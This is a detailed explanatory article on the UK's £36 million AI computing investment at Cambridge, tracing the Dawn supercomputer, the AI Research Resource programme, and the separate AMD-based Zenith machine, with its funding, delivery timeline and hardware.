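# The UK's £36 million expansion of the Cambridge AI supercomputer

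## What are Dawn and the AI Research Resource?

On 26 January 2026 the UK government announced £36 million for AI computing at the University of Cambridge. Ministers promised a sixfold rise in capacity there by spring, free for UK researchers and start-ups to use (UK government, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The money bought a second supercomputer, Zenith, although press reports such as Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* described an expansion of Dawn, the one Cambridge already ran.

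Dawn is a cluster of 1,024 Intel AI chips at the university's West Cambridge data centre, in service since early 2024. For most of that time, it has been one of two machines in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that gives researchers and smaller companies free time on AI supercomputers. The other machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, is much larger, with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

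### What an AI supercomputer is

A supercomputer is a large set of servers, or nodes, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. Each node has a few central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in ordinary computers. In a machine for AI, graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic, performing thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Chipmakers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires much the same calculation for every pixel. GPUs also suit neural networks, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. No entry in the result depends on another, so a GPU can calculate many of them at once.

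Dawn has 256 nodes. Each contains two Intel CPUs, about a terabyte of memory, and four Intel Max 1550 GPUs with 128 gigabytes of memory apiece, according to the University of Cambridge's documentation, *Dawn*. A big model will not fit on one GPU, or would take years to train there, so researchers spread the work across multiple GPUs. In a common arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different slice of the data. After each step, the GPUs exchange their corrections to the model and average them so that the copies stay identical.

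A training run repeats that exchange many thousands of times, and GPUs sit idle whenever the data arrive late. Dawn has one link of 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, a second for every GPU. A model of seven billion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so sending it once over one link takes a little over half a second. Calleja (2025), who directs research computing at Cambridge, said in a talk on Dawn that it has 34 kilometres of cabling and that all 1,024 ports can run at full speed at the same time. Dawn draws about a megawatt of power, and water running through the servers cools them.

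Operators allocate time on a supercomputer like Dawn in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. An entry-level AIRR award is currently up to 10,000 GPU hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for 100 hours. At full load, Dawn uses that many GPU hours in under ten hours.

FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measure a computer's speed. One operation is a single addition or multiplication. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, and an exaflop is 10^18. The University of Cambridge estimates that everyone on earth, each doing one calculation a second nonstop, would need about four years to match what an exaflop machine does in one second.

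A FLOPS figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits, and the usual 16-bit number about three. Long multiplication of two 16-digit numbers takes 256 single-digit products, while two three-digit numbers take only nine. Likewise, a circuit that multiplies short numbers is far smaller, so designers can fit more of these circuits on the same area of silicon. A 16-bit number also takes up a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit number, so four can be transferred in the time needed for one 64-bit number.

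Neural networks tolerate the rounding fairly well because their output depends on many numbers and small errors mostly cancel out. A simulation of the climate or a fusion reactor feeds each step's result into the next, so errors can build up and scientists usually want 64 bits. The same machine is much faster at lower precision. Computer Weekly gives Isambard-AI's speed as over 21 exaflops at 8 bits and over 250 petaflops at 64 bits, a factor of about 84.

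Dawn's best-known performance figure is 19.46 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, out of a theoretical 53.85. It comes from Linpack, the test used for the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. TOP500's *Dawn* shows the machine in 40th place in November 2023 and 92nd two years later. Its score had not changed, but it fell in the ranking because other sites had installed faster machines.

The partners launched Dawn as the UK's fastest AI supercomputer. According to a footnote by Dell Technologies (2023), the claim was based on Cambridge's own comparison of theoretical peak speeds at 16-bit precision, which no real program reaches. DatacenterDynamics, a trade magazine, called the title dubious in 2024. At 64-bit precision, Dawn was about level with ARCHER2, the national machine in Edinburgh, and Intel had not published the lower-precision results that would have settled the matter. The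 claim is still plausible, because ARCHER2 relies on CPUs and gains much less speed from lower precision than Dawn does.

### How Dawn came about

In the summer of 2022 the government commissioned the Future of Compute Review to assess the country's computing needs. The review reported in March 2023 that existing machines did not meet researchers' needs and were holding science back. Calleja, whose department contributed to the review, told DatacenterDynamics that the UK had been "radically underfunding this space" for 10 to 15 years. That month's Budget responded with a £900 million plan: £800 million for an exascale machine (one that reaches an exaflop), which later went to Edinburgh, and £100 million for a new AI Research Resource (AIRR). According to the University of Bristol, the government chose Bristol in September to host the first AIRR machine, Isambard-AI.

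Dawn became part of the public plan for AIRR on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary, tripled AIRR's budget to £300 million and named Cambridge as its second site. In *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the UK government promised that AIRR's two machines would give researchers more than 30 times the capacity of the country's largest public AI computing tools at the time.

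By that date the hardware was nearly ready. Cambridge, Intel, Dell and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the public body for fusion research, had spent two years designing the servers, cooling and network. StackHPC, a small Bristol company, worked on the software that lets users reach the machine as a cloud service. UKAEA was interested in Dawn because it wants to design a prototype fusion power plant largely in simulation. It also expected Dawn to help it work with the American laboratories that use Aurora, a far larger machine at Argonne National Laboratory with the same family of Intel GPUs. Delivery took eight weeks once Cambridge had placed the order, and the engineers had a TOP500 score three weeks later.

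Most AI researchers use Nvidia's chips, and Calleja had to defend the choice of Intel. He told DatacenterDynamics that a country spending hundreds of millions on hardware should put two-thirds into the market leader and one-third into building up its rivals, for the sake of price, delivery times and security. Intel's programming tools also work with other makers' chips, so users aren't tied to one supplier. Software written for Nvidia's chips might still run badly on others. Calleja, who directs Dawn, said in 2025 that his team had been surprised by how easily such programs ran on it, and he called their speed acceptable.

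Money may have helped too. DatacenterDynamics reported that Intel and Dell had offered to pay for this first phase in full, but ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding* reported a £75 million award to Dell for Dawn. The acknowledgement that Cambridge supplies for users' papers lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Dell and Intel as funders. Calleja calls the arrangement a co-investment. So the taxpayer and the vendors probably both paid, but their shares remain unclear.

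The machine opened slowly. Ministers said in November 2023 that it would be running within two months, and early access began in January 2024. AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that early users had only about 400 of the chips in July 2024, and that the full 1,024 came into public service in July 2025. Calleja counted 140 users on 65 projects in March 2025.

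### The second phase that nobody built

Cambridge's first announcement called the machine "Dawn Phase 1". The university hoped to follow it in 2024 with a Phase 2 with ten times the performance, though Calleja qualified the plan with "if taken forward". He repeated the aim and the condition in the University of Cambridge's *The Rise of Dawn* in February 2024.

Three weeks after the Bletchley summit, the Chancellor promised £500 million over two years to expand AIRR, according to the UK government's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023). The Autumn Statement earmarked the money for AIRR in general and did not mention Dawn, so Cambridge's share was never certain. DatacenterDynamics, however, described the whole sum as funding for Dawn's second phase.

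Labour won the general election of July 2024. At the start of August, BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that DSIT had confirmed it would not proceed with £1.3 billion of the previous government's commitments: £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for AIRR. DSIT said that the previous government had promised the money without ever allocating it in the department's budget. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative shadow secretary, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both statements can be true, because a department may have money left over in one year and still lack a budget for machines that cost hundreds of millions over several years.

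Kelly reports in *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government* that a DSIT spokesperson told the news site ITPro that AIRR's original £300 million in funding would continue as planned, while the extra £500 million would "no longer be taken forward". Citing The Register, Jackson (2024) described Dawn's second phase as "now at risk" in *UK Government Scraps £1.3bn Earmarked for AI and Tech Innovation*.

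Phase 2 seems to have lapsed without an announcement. The clearest evidence is Narayan's April 2026 answer, which still listed Dawn with its original 1,024 Intel chips. By contrast, in 2025 the same Labour government promised Edinburgh up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer. Cambridge got its next machine in 2026, two years later than it had hoped, with AMD chips instead of Intel ones.

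### The AI Research Resource

AIRR began with a strong link to AI safety. At Bletchley the government presented the two supercomputers as tools for learning how to make the most advanced models safe, with drug discovery and clean energy as further uses. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the risks of such models, was to have priority access, and the machines were also to support the new AI Safety Institute. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research and handles applications for AIRR time, repeated the promise of priority access in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*.

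AIRR invited applications for early access from across the UK in January 2025 and began taking regular applications on 17 July 2025, the day Bristol launched the full Isambard-AI. By then, its stated purpose had widened. DSIT's guidance for applicants, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025), justifies the programme by an acute shortage of public computing for AI research and by the government's plans for economic growth. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a strategy from the same month, still reserved a place for safety research by guaranteeing dedicated access for the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). It guaranteed the same for the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies.

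The roadmap also put AIRR's total capacity at 21 "AI exaflops", meaning exaflops at low precision. Isambard-AI alone accounts for 21, so either Dawn's contribution was too small to change the rounded total or DSIT did not count it. In both cases, Cambridge was a small part of the national resource before Zenith.

Dawn has since been dropped from the main application routes. In July 2026 Cambridge still described Zenith and Dawn as two AIRR systems. On 15 October UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in the entry-level route, according to the update log of UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The UK government's official programme page, *AI Research Resource*, now names only Isambard-AI and Zenith.

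Published figures for the cost of AIRR range from £250 million to £350 million, partly because they cover different things. The best documented is £300 million, the budget for the first phase. This consists of £225 million for Isambard-AI and the £75 million that ITPro reported for Dawn. Calleja gave the same total for the two machines in his March 2025 talk.

In its July 2025 guidance, DSIT put total government investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030 at about £350 million. It did not itemise the extra £50 million or so, though the long period suggests running costs. The guidance came six months before the £36 million announcement, and UKRI now gives "over £350 million" as the total for Isambard-AI and Zenith. The figure is best read as a rough guide, since it stayed about the same when Zenith replaced Dawn in the total.

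The £250 million figure has the weakest support. It comes from a blog, Zigzag Digital Associates (2025), which describes it as a pledge to "scale" AIRR, not the price of the existing machines. The official commitment is larger. In the roadmap, DSIT committed over £1 billion to raise AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, to 420 AI exaflops, and listed Edinburgh's £750 million separately. The blogger may have subtracted the £750 million from the £1 billion.

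## What did the government promise in January 2026, and what arrived?

In its press release of 26 January 2026, DSIT promised £36 million, a sixfold rise in AIRR's capacity at Cambridge by spring, and free access for researchers and start-ups. The new capacity would come from AMD's MI355X, a GPU that AIRR had never offered. Dell would supply the servers and StackHPC the software, as they had for Dawn.

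The government kept most of these promises, but late. Zenith has the AMD chips, and it belongs to AIRR, so researchers and start-ups can apply for free time on it. Early access began in August 2026 instead of the promised spring. Whether capacity rose sixfold depends on which speeds are compared and whether Dawn is still included in the total.

In the summary of its press release, the UK government promised the increase "by spring 2026". Further down, it wrote that the extra computing power would arrive "as early as Spring 2026", which gives only the earliest possible date, so the deadline was less firm than the summary suggested. Baroness Lloyd of Effra kept to "by spring" in answer to a question in the House of Lords on 16 February.

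DSIT also listed everyday benefits: tools that help doctors spot diseases earlier, technology that cuts waiting times, and climate models that help communities prepare for extreme weather. These were hopes for what researchers might build, and DSIT set no dates or measures for them. Narayan, the AI minister, gave a more concrete reason for the purchase, arguing that buying a wider range of technology would make the country's computing more resilient. AMD would be AIRR's third chip supplier, after Nvidia and Intel.

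### A new machine beside Dawn

DSIT mentioned a new machine in only one sentence of the press release, where it wrote that the investment included "backing a new National Computational Resource supercomputer at Cambridge". It did not name this machine or explain how it related to Dawn. A quick reader would have concluded that Dawn itself was getting the new chips. Tariq Hussain, who runs Dell's UK public-sector business, spoke of integrating servers with AMD chips "into the DAWN supercomputer", and Sir John Aston, Cambridge's pro-vice-chancellor for research, welcomed an expansion of Dawn's power.

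The University of Cambridge published its own adaptation of the text, with every mention of Dawn removed. Even Aston's quotation refers to "Cambridge's supercomputer" instead. The university presumably knew that it was buying a separate machine and wanted to avoid the mistake. But it also cut the sentence about the new National Computational Resource and still announced that "the University of Cambridge's AI supercomputer" would get six times more powerful, so its readers were even less likely to learn that there would be two machines.

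The press mostly followed the government's wording. ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK's most powerful supercomputers* reported that Dawn would receive AMD accelerators. Techzine's *DAWN supercomputer gets upgrade and swaps Intel for AMD* went further, saying that the AMD processors would replace the Intel ones. DSIT had announced no such replacement, and Techzine cited another news site, Neowin, as its source. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, was the most accurate. It also described an upgrade to Dawn, but added that the money would support a new system called Zenith. In June, after the launch, National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* repeated the mistake by calling Zenith "the upgraded version of the Dawn supercomputer".

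Dawn still had all its Intel GPUs when Narayan answered a question in Parliament on 27 April 2026, three months after the announcement.

Zenith's hardware also shows that it is not an upgrade of Dawn. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, each Zenith node has eight GPUs, twice as many as a Dawn node, and its CPUs, like its GPUs, come from AMD. Changing the GPUs in a Dawn server would therefore not produce a Zenith node. Researchers log in to Zenith through its own servers, submit work to its own queue and use a separate budget of GPU hours. Those who already have a Dawn account keep the same security set-up, because one team runs both machines.

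"Expansion" accurately described what happened to AIRR at Cambridge, but not what happened to Dawn. A shared grant number may help explain how the two became confused. Cambridge asks researchers to cite the grants behind a machine when they publish results from it, and the AIRR grant number for Zenith, ST/Z000890/1, is the same as Dawn's. Officials may therefore have treated the purchase as an extension of the Dawn project, even though it paid for new hardware.

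### Where the £36 million came from

Varsity reported that £16 million of the total would come from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI. The press release does not give this breakdown, but Cambridge's wording for acknowledgements supports the idea of two sources, since it credits AIRR and a second programme, the National Compute Resource (NCR), each with its own grant number. It also names the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which has taken over AIRR from DSIT.

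The NCR programme is broader than AIRR. UKRI set it up to provide university-run supercomputers for every field of research, including fields whose researchers have never used one. UKRI's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* gives examples ranging from a scientist mapping the human genome to a historian analysing digital archives. By the end of February 2026, UKRI had announced £76 million for four such machines, at Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and University College London (UCL). It also promised centres to train people to use the machines.

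UKRI did not publish Cambridge's share with the announcement. ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research* gives the amounts for Birmingham, Edinburgh and UCL. They add up to £57 million, which leaves about £19 million for Cambridge.

| University | Machine | Main processors | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Cirrus | CPUs | £19.5 million |
| UCL | Charger | CPUs | £19.5 million |
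| Birmingham | Baskerville | GPUs | £18 million |
| Cambridge | Zenith | GPUs | about £19 million (the remainder) |

The remainder is close to the £20 million that Varsity reported, and rounding could explain the difference. If UKRI rounded the total to the nearest million and each award to the nearest half million, Cambridge's share could be between about £17.8 million and £20.3 million. So the UKRI part of the £36 million is very probably Cambridge's NCR award.

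The government therefore seems to have announced about £20 million twice, once in the £36 million for Cambridge and again in the £76 million for the four universities. If so, the two announcements total about £92 million (the £76 million NCR programme plus DSIT's £16 million) rather than £112 million.

UKRI's NCR funding covers both equipment and five years of expert service, up to 2031. If Cambridge's award follows that pattern, part of the £36 million will pay for the people who run Zenith and help its users, so dividing the full sum by the number of GPUs would overstate what each one cost. Neither UKRI nor Cambridge has published how much goes on hardware, and it is unclear whether DSIT's £16 million includes any running costs.

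Joint funding also means that AIRR users will have to share Zenith's hours with other NCR users. DSIT presented the £36 million as an increase in the capacity of AIRR, which exists for AI. But more than half of the money seems to have come from a programme for all research, including conventional simulations that don't use AI. The University of Cambridge presents the combination as a benefit, and its account of the launch describes Zenith as a platform designed to bring simulation and AI researchers together on one machine.

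UKRI expected at least two of the four machines to open in summer 2026 and all four to be running by 2026 to 2027. Edinburgh was ahead because its award enlarges an existing machine, Cirrus, while Cambridge had to install a new one. In March, *Cirrus* (2026), from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, described Cirrus as the only one of the four in operation. EPCC expected it to more than double in size within a few months.

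### From announcement to first users

Work on Zenith began long before ministers announced it. After the launch in June 2026, Cambridge's research computing team wrote in the University of Cambridge's *Zenith* that it had put in 18 months of intense work, so it must have started around the end of 2024. Procurement followed in late 2025. The purchase was well advanced by the time of the press release, so a spring date was not unreasonable.

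Electricity was one likely obstacle, because Dawn alone can draw about a megawatt and shares its data hall with other Cambridge research systems. The university had been upgrading the building's power and cooling since June 2025 to make room for more services. In December, the University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption* listed the hall's capacity as 1.0 megawatts, with an increase to 1.8 megawatts planned for the last week of March.

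That date slipped. By 10 March the hall had reached 1.3 megawatts, and the University of Cambridge had moved the final step to mid-April, with full-load testing until the 27th. Dawn would have to shut down while engineers transferred equipment to the new supply. Zenith does not appear in the schedule, so its link to the power work is an inference. Still, a large new machine would have needed the extra power, and a delay of two or three weeks would have used up much of the time left before the end of spring.

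Installation was still under way on 22 April. Narayan's answer to Parliament five days later listed no new chips at Cambridge, but that proves little because the question was only about Isambard-AI and Dawn.

The university launched Zenith on 10 June at the Ray Dolby Centre, its physics building. The speakers included James Frith, a minister at DSIT, and Lisa Su, who runs AMD. The hardware was working by then. According to the trade publication Capacity, two Cambridge systems that form part of Zenith ranked 67th and 68th in that month's TOP500 list and were the first on it to use MI355X chips.

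A few researchers seem to have had access already. Scott Hosking, who leads environmental forecasting at the Alan Turing Institute, told the launch audience that his team had used Zenith to retrain IceNet, a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice, and had found further gains in accuracy. Early access for users in general began in August.

Whether the government met its spring deadline depends on when the machine counts as delivered. Spring ends on 31 May for meteorologists and at the solstice, around 21 June, for astronomers. The launch event meets the deadline only by the astronomers' definition. For researchers waiting for GPU hours, the August date matters more, and it is about two months late even by that definition.

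The delay is fairly small for a machine of this kind. Dawn took about a year and a half to go from early access to full public service. DSIT erred in January by publishing a target for the whole increase that left no time for testing between installation and use.

Early access is a trial period in which researchers do real work while engineers continue to find and fix faults. Cambridge planned to move Zenith to full production, its normal service, in the last quarter of 2026, but does not appear to have announced that step by late November. On 22 November, Zenith's user guide still described it as a newly launched service that had entered early access in August. The guide also warned that a standard tool for starting AI training jobs worked only within a single node, because communication between nodes failed. Users who needed several nodes had to start their jobs another way.

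The label in the guide is weak evidence, however, because Cambridge's guide to Dawn still lists that machine as entering early access in January 2024 and doesn't mention the full service that followed. UKRI's decision in October is better evidence. It put Zenith in AIRR's regular entry-level route, so researchers can now apply for time on it in the ordinary way.

Another interruption may come in December. In its March schedule, Cambridge provisionally set aside 8 to 15 December to connect the data centre's old and new power supplies, so that one can take over if the other fails. It warned of a full shutdown of up to eight days, plus the time to stop and restart the machines. Cambridge had originally planned the work for April, with an outage of at least three days. If the December dates hold and Zenith depends on the same supplies, its users will lose more than a week of the quarter in which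 full production was due.

### What has become of Dawn

Dawn's position was already unclear when Zenith launched in June. Cambridge University Hospitals, the NHS trust that runs Addenbrooke's Hospital, welcomed Zenith and said it "replaces Cambridge's previous supercomputer, DAWN". It soon became clear that researchers still depended on Dawn.

Dawn went offline on 27 June, during a record-breaking heatwave, and full access returned on 6 July, according to OpenWeather's *Too hot to compute* (2026). OpenWeather sells forecasts and used the incident to advertise them, but its dates broadly fit other reports. Carbon Brief's daily news summary, *‘Thousands flee’ from wildfires*, cites a report in The Times that Dawn was still offline after the June heat and that cancer research was on hold. Dawn's users also include British Antarctic Survey scientists studying sea ice.

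The university gave the cause only as "technical issues during the hot weather". Scientific Computing World's *Heatwave forces temporary shutdown of Cambridge's Dawn AI supercomputer* placed those issues at the West Cambridge data centre. OpenWeather wrote that the cooling had reportedly failed. This is plausible, because a faulty chiller had also stopped work there in August 2025. Affected researchers reported no lost data and did not expect to repeat the jobs that had stopped. The shutdown interrupted their work, so Dawn must still have been in service more than two weeks after Zenith's launch.

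In July the University of Cambridge was still inviting applications for both machines, but in October UKRI dropped Dawn from the entry-level route. The UK government still lists Intel as a partner on its AIRR page, although the two machines now named there, Isambard-AI and Zenith, don't use Intel GPUs.

Dawn has probably not closed. In mid-November the University of Cambridge still had Dawn's user guide online, listing all 256 nodes and explaining how to get access through DSIT and UKRI. A copy of the Zenith guide from a week later lists Dawn among the services for which existing users may already have an account. A guide can stay online after a machine has gone, so neither page proves that Dawn is still running. Most likely, Cambridge is keeping Dawn running for existing projects while AIRR sends new applicants to Zenith. Neither the university nor the government seems to have published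 a closing date.

The hospital trust's statement was therefore premature in June, but it describes fairly well what AIRR did in October. This affects two of the January promises. New applicants at Cambridge now get Zenith instead of Dawn, so counting both machines overstates the increase available to them. AIRR's two named machines also again come from two chip suppliers, Nvidia and AMD. The government has replaced Intel with AMD, which improves resilience less than adding a third supplier would have.

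### Sunrise and the Sovereign AI Innovation Lab

At the June event, Cambridge also presented two projects that the £36 million does not fund. Sunrise is a supercomputer for research on fusion power. The Sovereign AI Innovation Lab (SAIL) is a partnership with AMD and Dell to develop and test AI software and services.

National Technology News reported that the government committed £45 million to Sunrise in March 2026. The money, which is more than the whole sum for Zenith, comes from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. UKAEA, the fusion research body that helped design Dawn, owns the machine, and Cambridge operates it. AMD (2026) describes Sunrise as built on the same Cambridge-designed architecture as Zenith, so the university can apply much of what it learns on one machine to the other.

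Zenith is open to many fields, but Sunrise is only for research on fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. Its users will simulate turbulence in plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place, and look for materials that can survive inside a power plant. They will also study how a plant could produce its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen used as fuel. Tim Bestwick, UKAEA's interim chief executive, said at the launch that researchers could save time and money by testing designs on Sunrise before anyone builds them. The University of Cambridge describes Sunrise as a 1.4-megawatt machine and the world's largest supercomputer dedicated to fusion.

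The university had planned to power up Sunrise in June, but AMD wrote on 10 June that it was "being built now". Some accounts of the event nevertheless suggest that Sunrise opened on the same day as Zenith. Sunrise is also the first phase of the AI Growth Zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, UKAEA's main site. Growth zones are areas the government has chosen for new AI data centres.

SAIL was at an even earlier stage. AMD's headline announced a launch, but the text described "plans to establish" the lab and gave no budget or opening date. Cambridge's Research Computing Service will host it. Companies, hospitals and public bodies would be able to test AI systems there before using them, with secure settings for sensitive data. The partners also want to develop open-source software that runs on AMD's chips.

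AMD has a commercial interest in that work because many researchers stay with Nvidia, whose chips already run their programs. Zenith's users could also benefit if the lab makes it easier to move programs to AMD hardware. Calleja described SAIL as a way to keep developing the technology, and said Zenith provides capacity for the country while Sunrise serves a single mission.

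## How does the new machine, Zenith, work?

Zenith is a cluster of Dell servers, each with eight AMD GPUs. It probably has 72 servers, or 576 GPUs in total, a little over half as many as Dawn. Each GPU has more than twice the memory of a Dawn GPU, so one Zenith server can train models that Dawn has to split across three servers. Most programs written in PyTorch, the usual toolkit for AI research, run on Zenith unchanged, but in November 2026 some jobs that used several servers still needed a workaround.

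### The chip and the node

AMD's MI355X has 256 compute units, small processors that work side by side. When a neural network multiplies two large tables of numbers, the software divides the result into blocks and assigns each block to a compute unit. The unit fetches the rows and columns it needs, multiplies them in dedicated circuits, writes the answer to memory and starts on another block. The MI355X's count can't be compared with the 1,024 compute units in each of Dawn's Intel GPUs, because Intel and AMD use the term for circuits of different sizes.

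The chip handles numbers of 64, 32, 16, 8, 6 or 4 bits, so it suits both the simulations and the AI work that Zenith's two funding programmes support. Four bits allow only 16 values, so to keep enough accuracy, software usually splits the numbers into small groups and stores one scaling factor for each group.

Each GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory in the same package as the processor. The University of Cambridge gives the memory bandwidth of a node as 64 terabytes (TB) a second, or 8 TB a second for each GPU. At that rate, a GPU could read all of its memory in about 40 milliseconds.

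Memory bandwidth often limits a language model's speed more than arithmetic does. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the GPU has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Reading them takes 17.5 milliseconds, so one GPU can produce at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. It can serve several users with little extra time per token, because each time it reads the parameters it can use them for every user.

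The node also has two AMD EPYC processors with 64 cores each. These CPUs load the data, prepare it and pass it to the GPUs. Several users can share a node, and each gets 16 CPU cores for every GPU they request.

### How many GPUs does Zenith have?

Neither the government nor the university appears to have published a figure. In guidance updated in June 2026, DSIT gave GPU counts for Isambard-AI and Dawn but did not mention Zenith. The best evidence is the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026), which has Zenith in 68th place with 156,672 "cores". That total includes the GPUs' compute units as well as the CPU cores. A Zenith node has 128 CPU cores and 8 × 256 = 2,048 compute units, so the number of nodes is:

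156,672 ÷ (128 + 2,048) = 72

Zenith's 72 nodes have eight GPUs each, for a total of 576. TOP500 lists the machine's theoretical peak speed as 46.16 petaflops, or about 80 teraflops (trillion operations a second) per GPU. This fits that count, since AMD rates the chip at 78.6 teraflops for 64-bit arithmetic and the CPUs account for the rest.

The calculation gives the size of the ranked system, which may be smaller than the whole machine. Operators sometimes leave nodes out of a Linpack run because they are faulty or busy. Lockwood notes in *Isambard-AI* that the Bristol machine entered the list with 1,260 of its 1,362 nodes (92.5%). If Cambridge used the same share of Zenith, the full machine would have about 78 nodes and 620 GPUs.

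The entry for Sunrise, the fusion machine with the same design, is a stronger reason for doubt. It is one place above Zenith's in the ranking and has the same core count, measured speed and test problem size. UKAEA's *SUNRISE* says the machine has 672 GPUs, or 84 nodes, but the entry covers only 72 nodes. Two separate tests would be unlikely to match so exactly, so Cambridge probably ran the test once, on 72 nodes, and submitted the result for both machines.

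The simplest explanation is that Zenith has 72 nodes and that the larger Sunrise entered the list with a result from a system of that size. But 72 could also be the number of nodes that were ready on one of the machines. Cambridge has not published a count, so 576 GPUs is best treated as a likely minimum.

The ranking identifies one of the two systems as Sunrise, so Zenith's real total is certainly not 1,152 GPUs. Capacity's *AMD powers 41% of new Top500 systems* (2026) described both systems as parts of Zenith, which would imply that figure.

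Isambard-AI, which also serves scientists, has more than nine times as many GPUs as Zenith. The University of Cambridge's *DSIT minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer* nevertheless describes Zenith as the UK's largest "AI-for-science platform". That can only be true of a narrower category, such as machines designed from the start for both AI and simulation. UKAEA more cautiously describes Zenith as one of the largest.

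### Network, storage and cooling

The nodes communicate over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Its network cards can copy data directly from one server's memory to another's, so the CPUs don't have to handle every piece. Each link in Zenith carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, twice as much as in Dawn.

Even so, sending a 140 GB model over one network link takes 2.8 seconds, 160 times as long as reading it from GPU memory. Programmers therefore try to keep the most frequent data exchanges inside a node, where the GPUs have faster direct connections.

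Zenith keeps files on separate storage systems that users can reach from any node. Each user's home directory holds 50 GB, too little for the 140 GB model, so data, models and most software go into larger project storage. Cambridge does not appear to have published what hardware this storage uses. Zenith may use something similar to Sunrise's file system, which comes from WEKA, a company whose software spreads files across many drives so that hundreds of GPUs can read them at once.

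TOP500 lists Zenith's servers as Dell's XE9785L, a liquid-cooled model. Coolant flows through a metal plate attached to each chip and carries the heat away, as it does in Sunrise. Calleja told DatacenterDynamics in 2024 that all the centre's newer servers were water-cooled. At that time, cooling and other overheads added 14% to the electricity the computers used.

Sunrise's power rating gives a rough estimate of Zenith's. Dividing Sunrise's 1.4 megawatts among its 84 GPU nodes gives about 17 kilowatts each, as much as eight electric heaters. The true figure is lower, because the 1.4 megawatts also covers a large group of CPU-only servers. If Zenith's nodes draw no more than Sunrise's, all 72 would need at most 1.2 megawatts.

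Dawn draws about a megawatt, so running it and Zenith at full load might exceed the data hall's planned 1.8 megawatts, especially as the hall also houses other systems. That would be a reason to wind Dawn down, although Cambridge has not said why it would do so.

### Why memory matters

The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, so it fits easily on one Zenith GPU, which holds 309 GB, but is about 3 GB too big for a Dawn GPU, which holds 137 GB. These capacities are in ordinary gigabytes. Cambridge gives them in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger.

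On Dawn, a researcher has to split the model between two GPUs, which then exchange intermediate results for every token. On Zenith, one GPU holds the whole model and has 169 GB of memory left over. The GPU uses some of that space to store data for each token in a conversation. For a model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 70B, this data takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, so there is room for roughly half a million tokens across all users.

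Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. With Adam, a standard training method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its latest correction
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that small corrections don't disappear in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past corrections, which set the size of the next step

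For a model with 70 billion parameters, that makes 1.12 TB. Training also produces activations, the intermediate results that the GPUs keep until they have calculated the corrections. The size of the activations depends on how much text the model processes at once.

| | Zenith | Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 309 GB | 137 GB |
| GPUs per node | 8 | 4 |
| Memory per node | 2.47 TB | 0.55 TB |
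| To run a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs |
| To train it, before activations | 1 node | 3 nodes |
| Largest model one node can train, before activations | about 154 billion parameters | about 34 billion parameters |

One Zenith node has 1.35 TB left for activations, while three Dawn nodes together have about 0.5 TB left. The Zenith job also avoids the slower network.

Although a model of this size fits on one node, training it from scratch on the node's eight GPUs would take years. A single node is more useful for fine-tuning, in which researchers adapt an existing model using much less data.

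Zenith has only about a quarter more GPU memory in total than Dawn, so its main advantage is that each GPU and node has more memory. Projects with large models benefit most. A team that runs hundreds of small, separate experiments gains little from the extra memory, since each of its models would also fit on a Dawn GPU.

### Running a job

Once a project has an award, its members receive an invitation to Cambridge's access portal and wait for staff to set up their accounts. They then connect from their own computers over an encrypted link and enter a one-time security code. This takes them to a login node, a shared server for editing files and submitting work. Zenith's login nodes have a different type of processor from its GPU nodes, so a program built on one may not suit the other. Cambridge advises users to develop their programs in a short interactive session on a GPU node.

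Slurm, a program that many supercomputer centres use, decides who gets which GPUs and when. Users specify the number of nodes and GPUs they need, a time limit and the project whose GPU hours the job will use. Slurm adds the request to Zenith's queue and starts the job when enough GPUs are free. Short jobs often start sooner, because Slurm can run them on idle nodes while it waits for enough nodes to start a larger job. Interactive sessions use a project's GPU hours in the same way as queued jobs.

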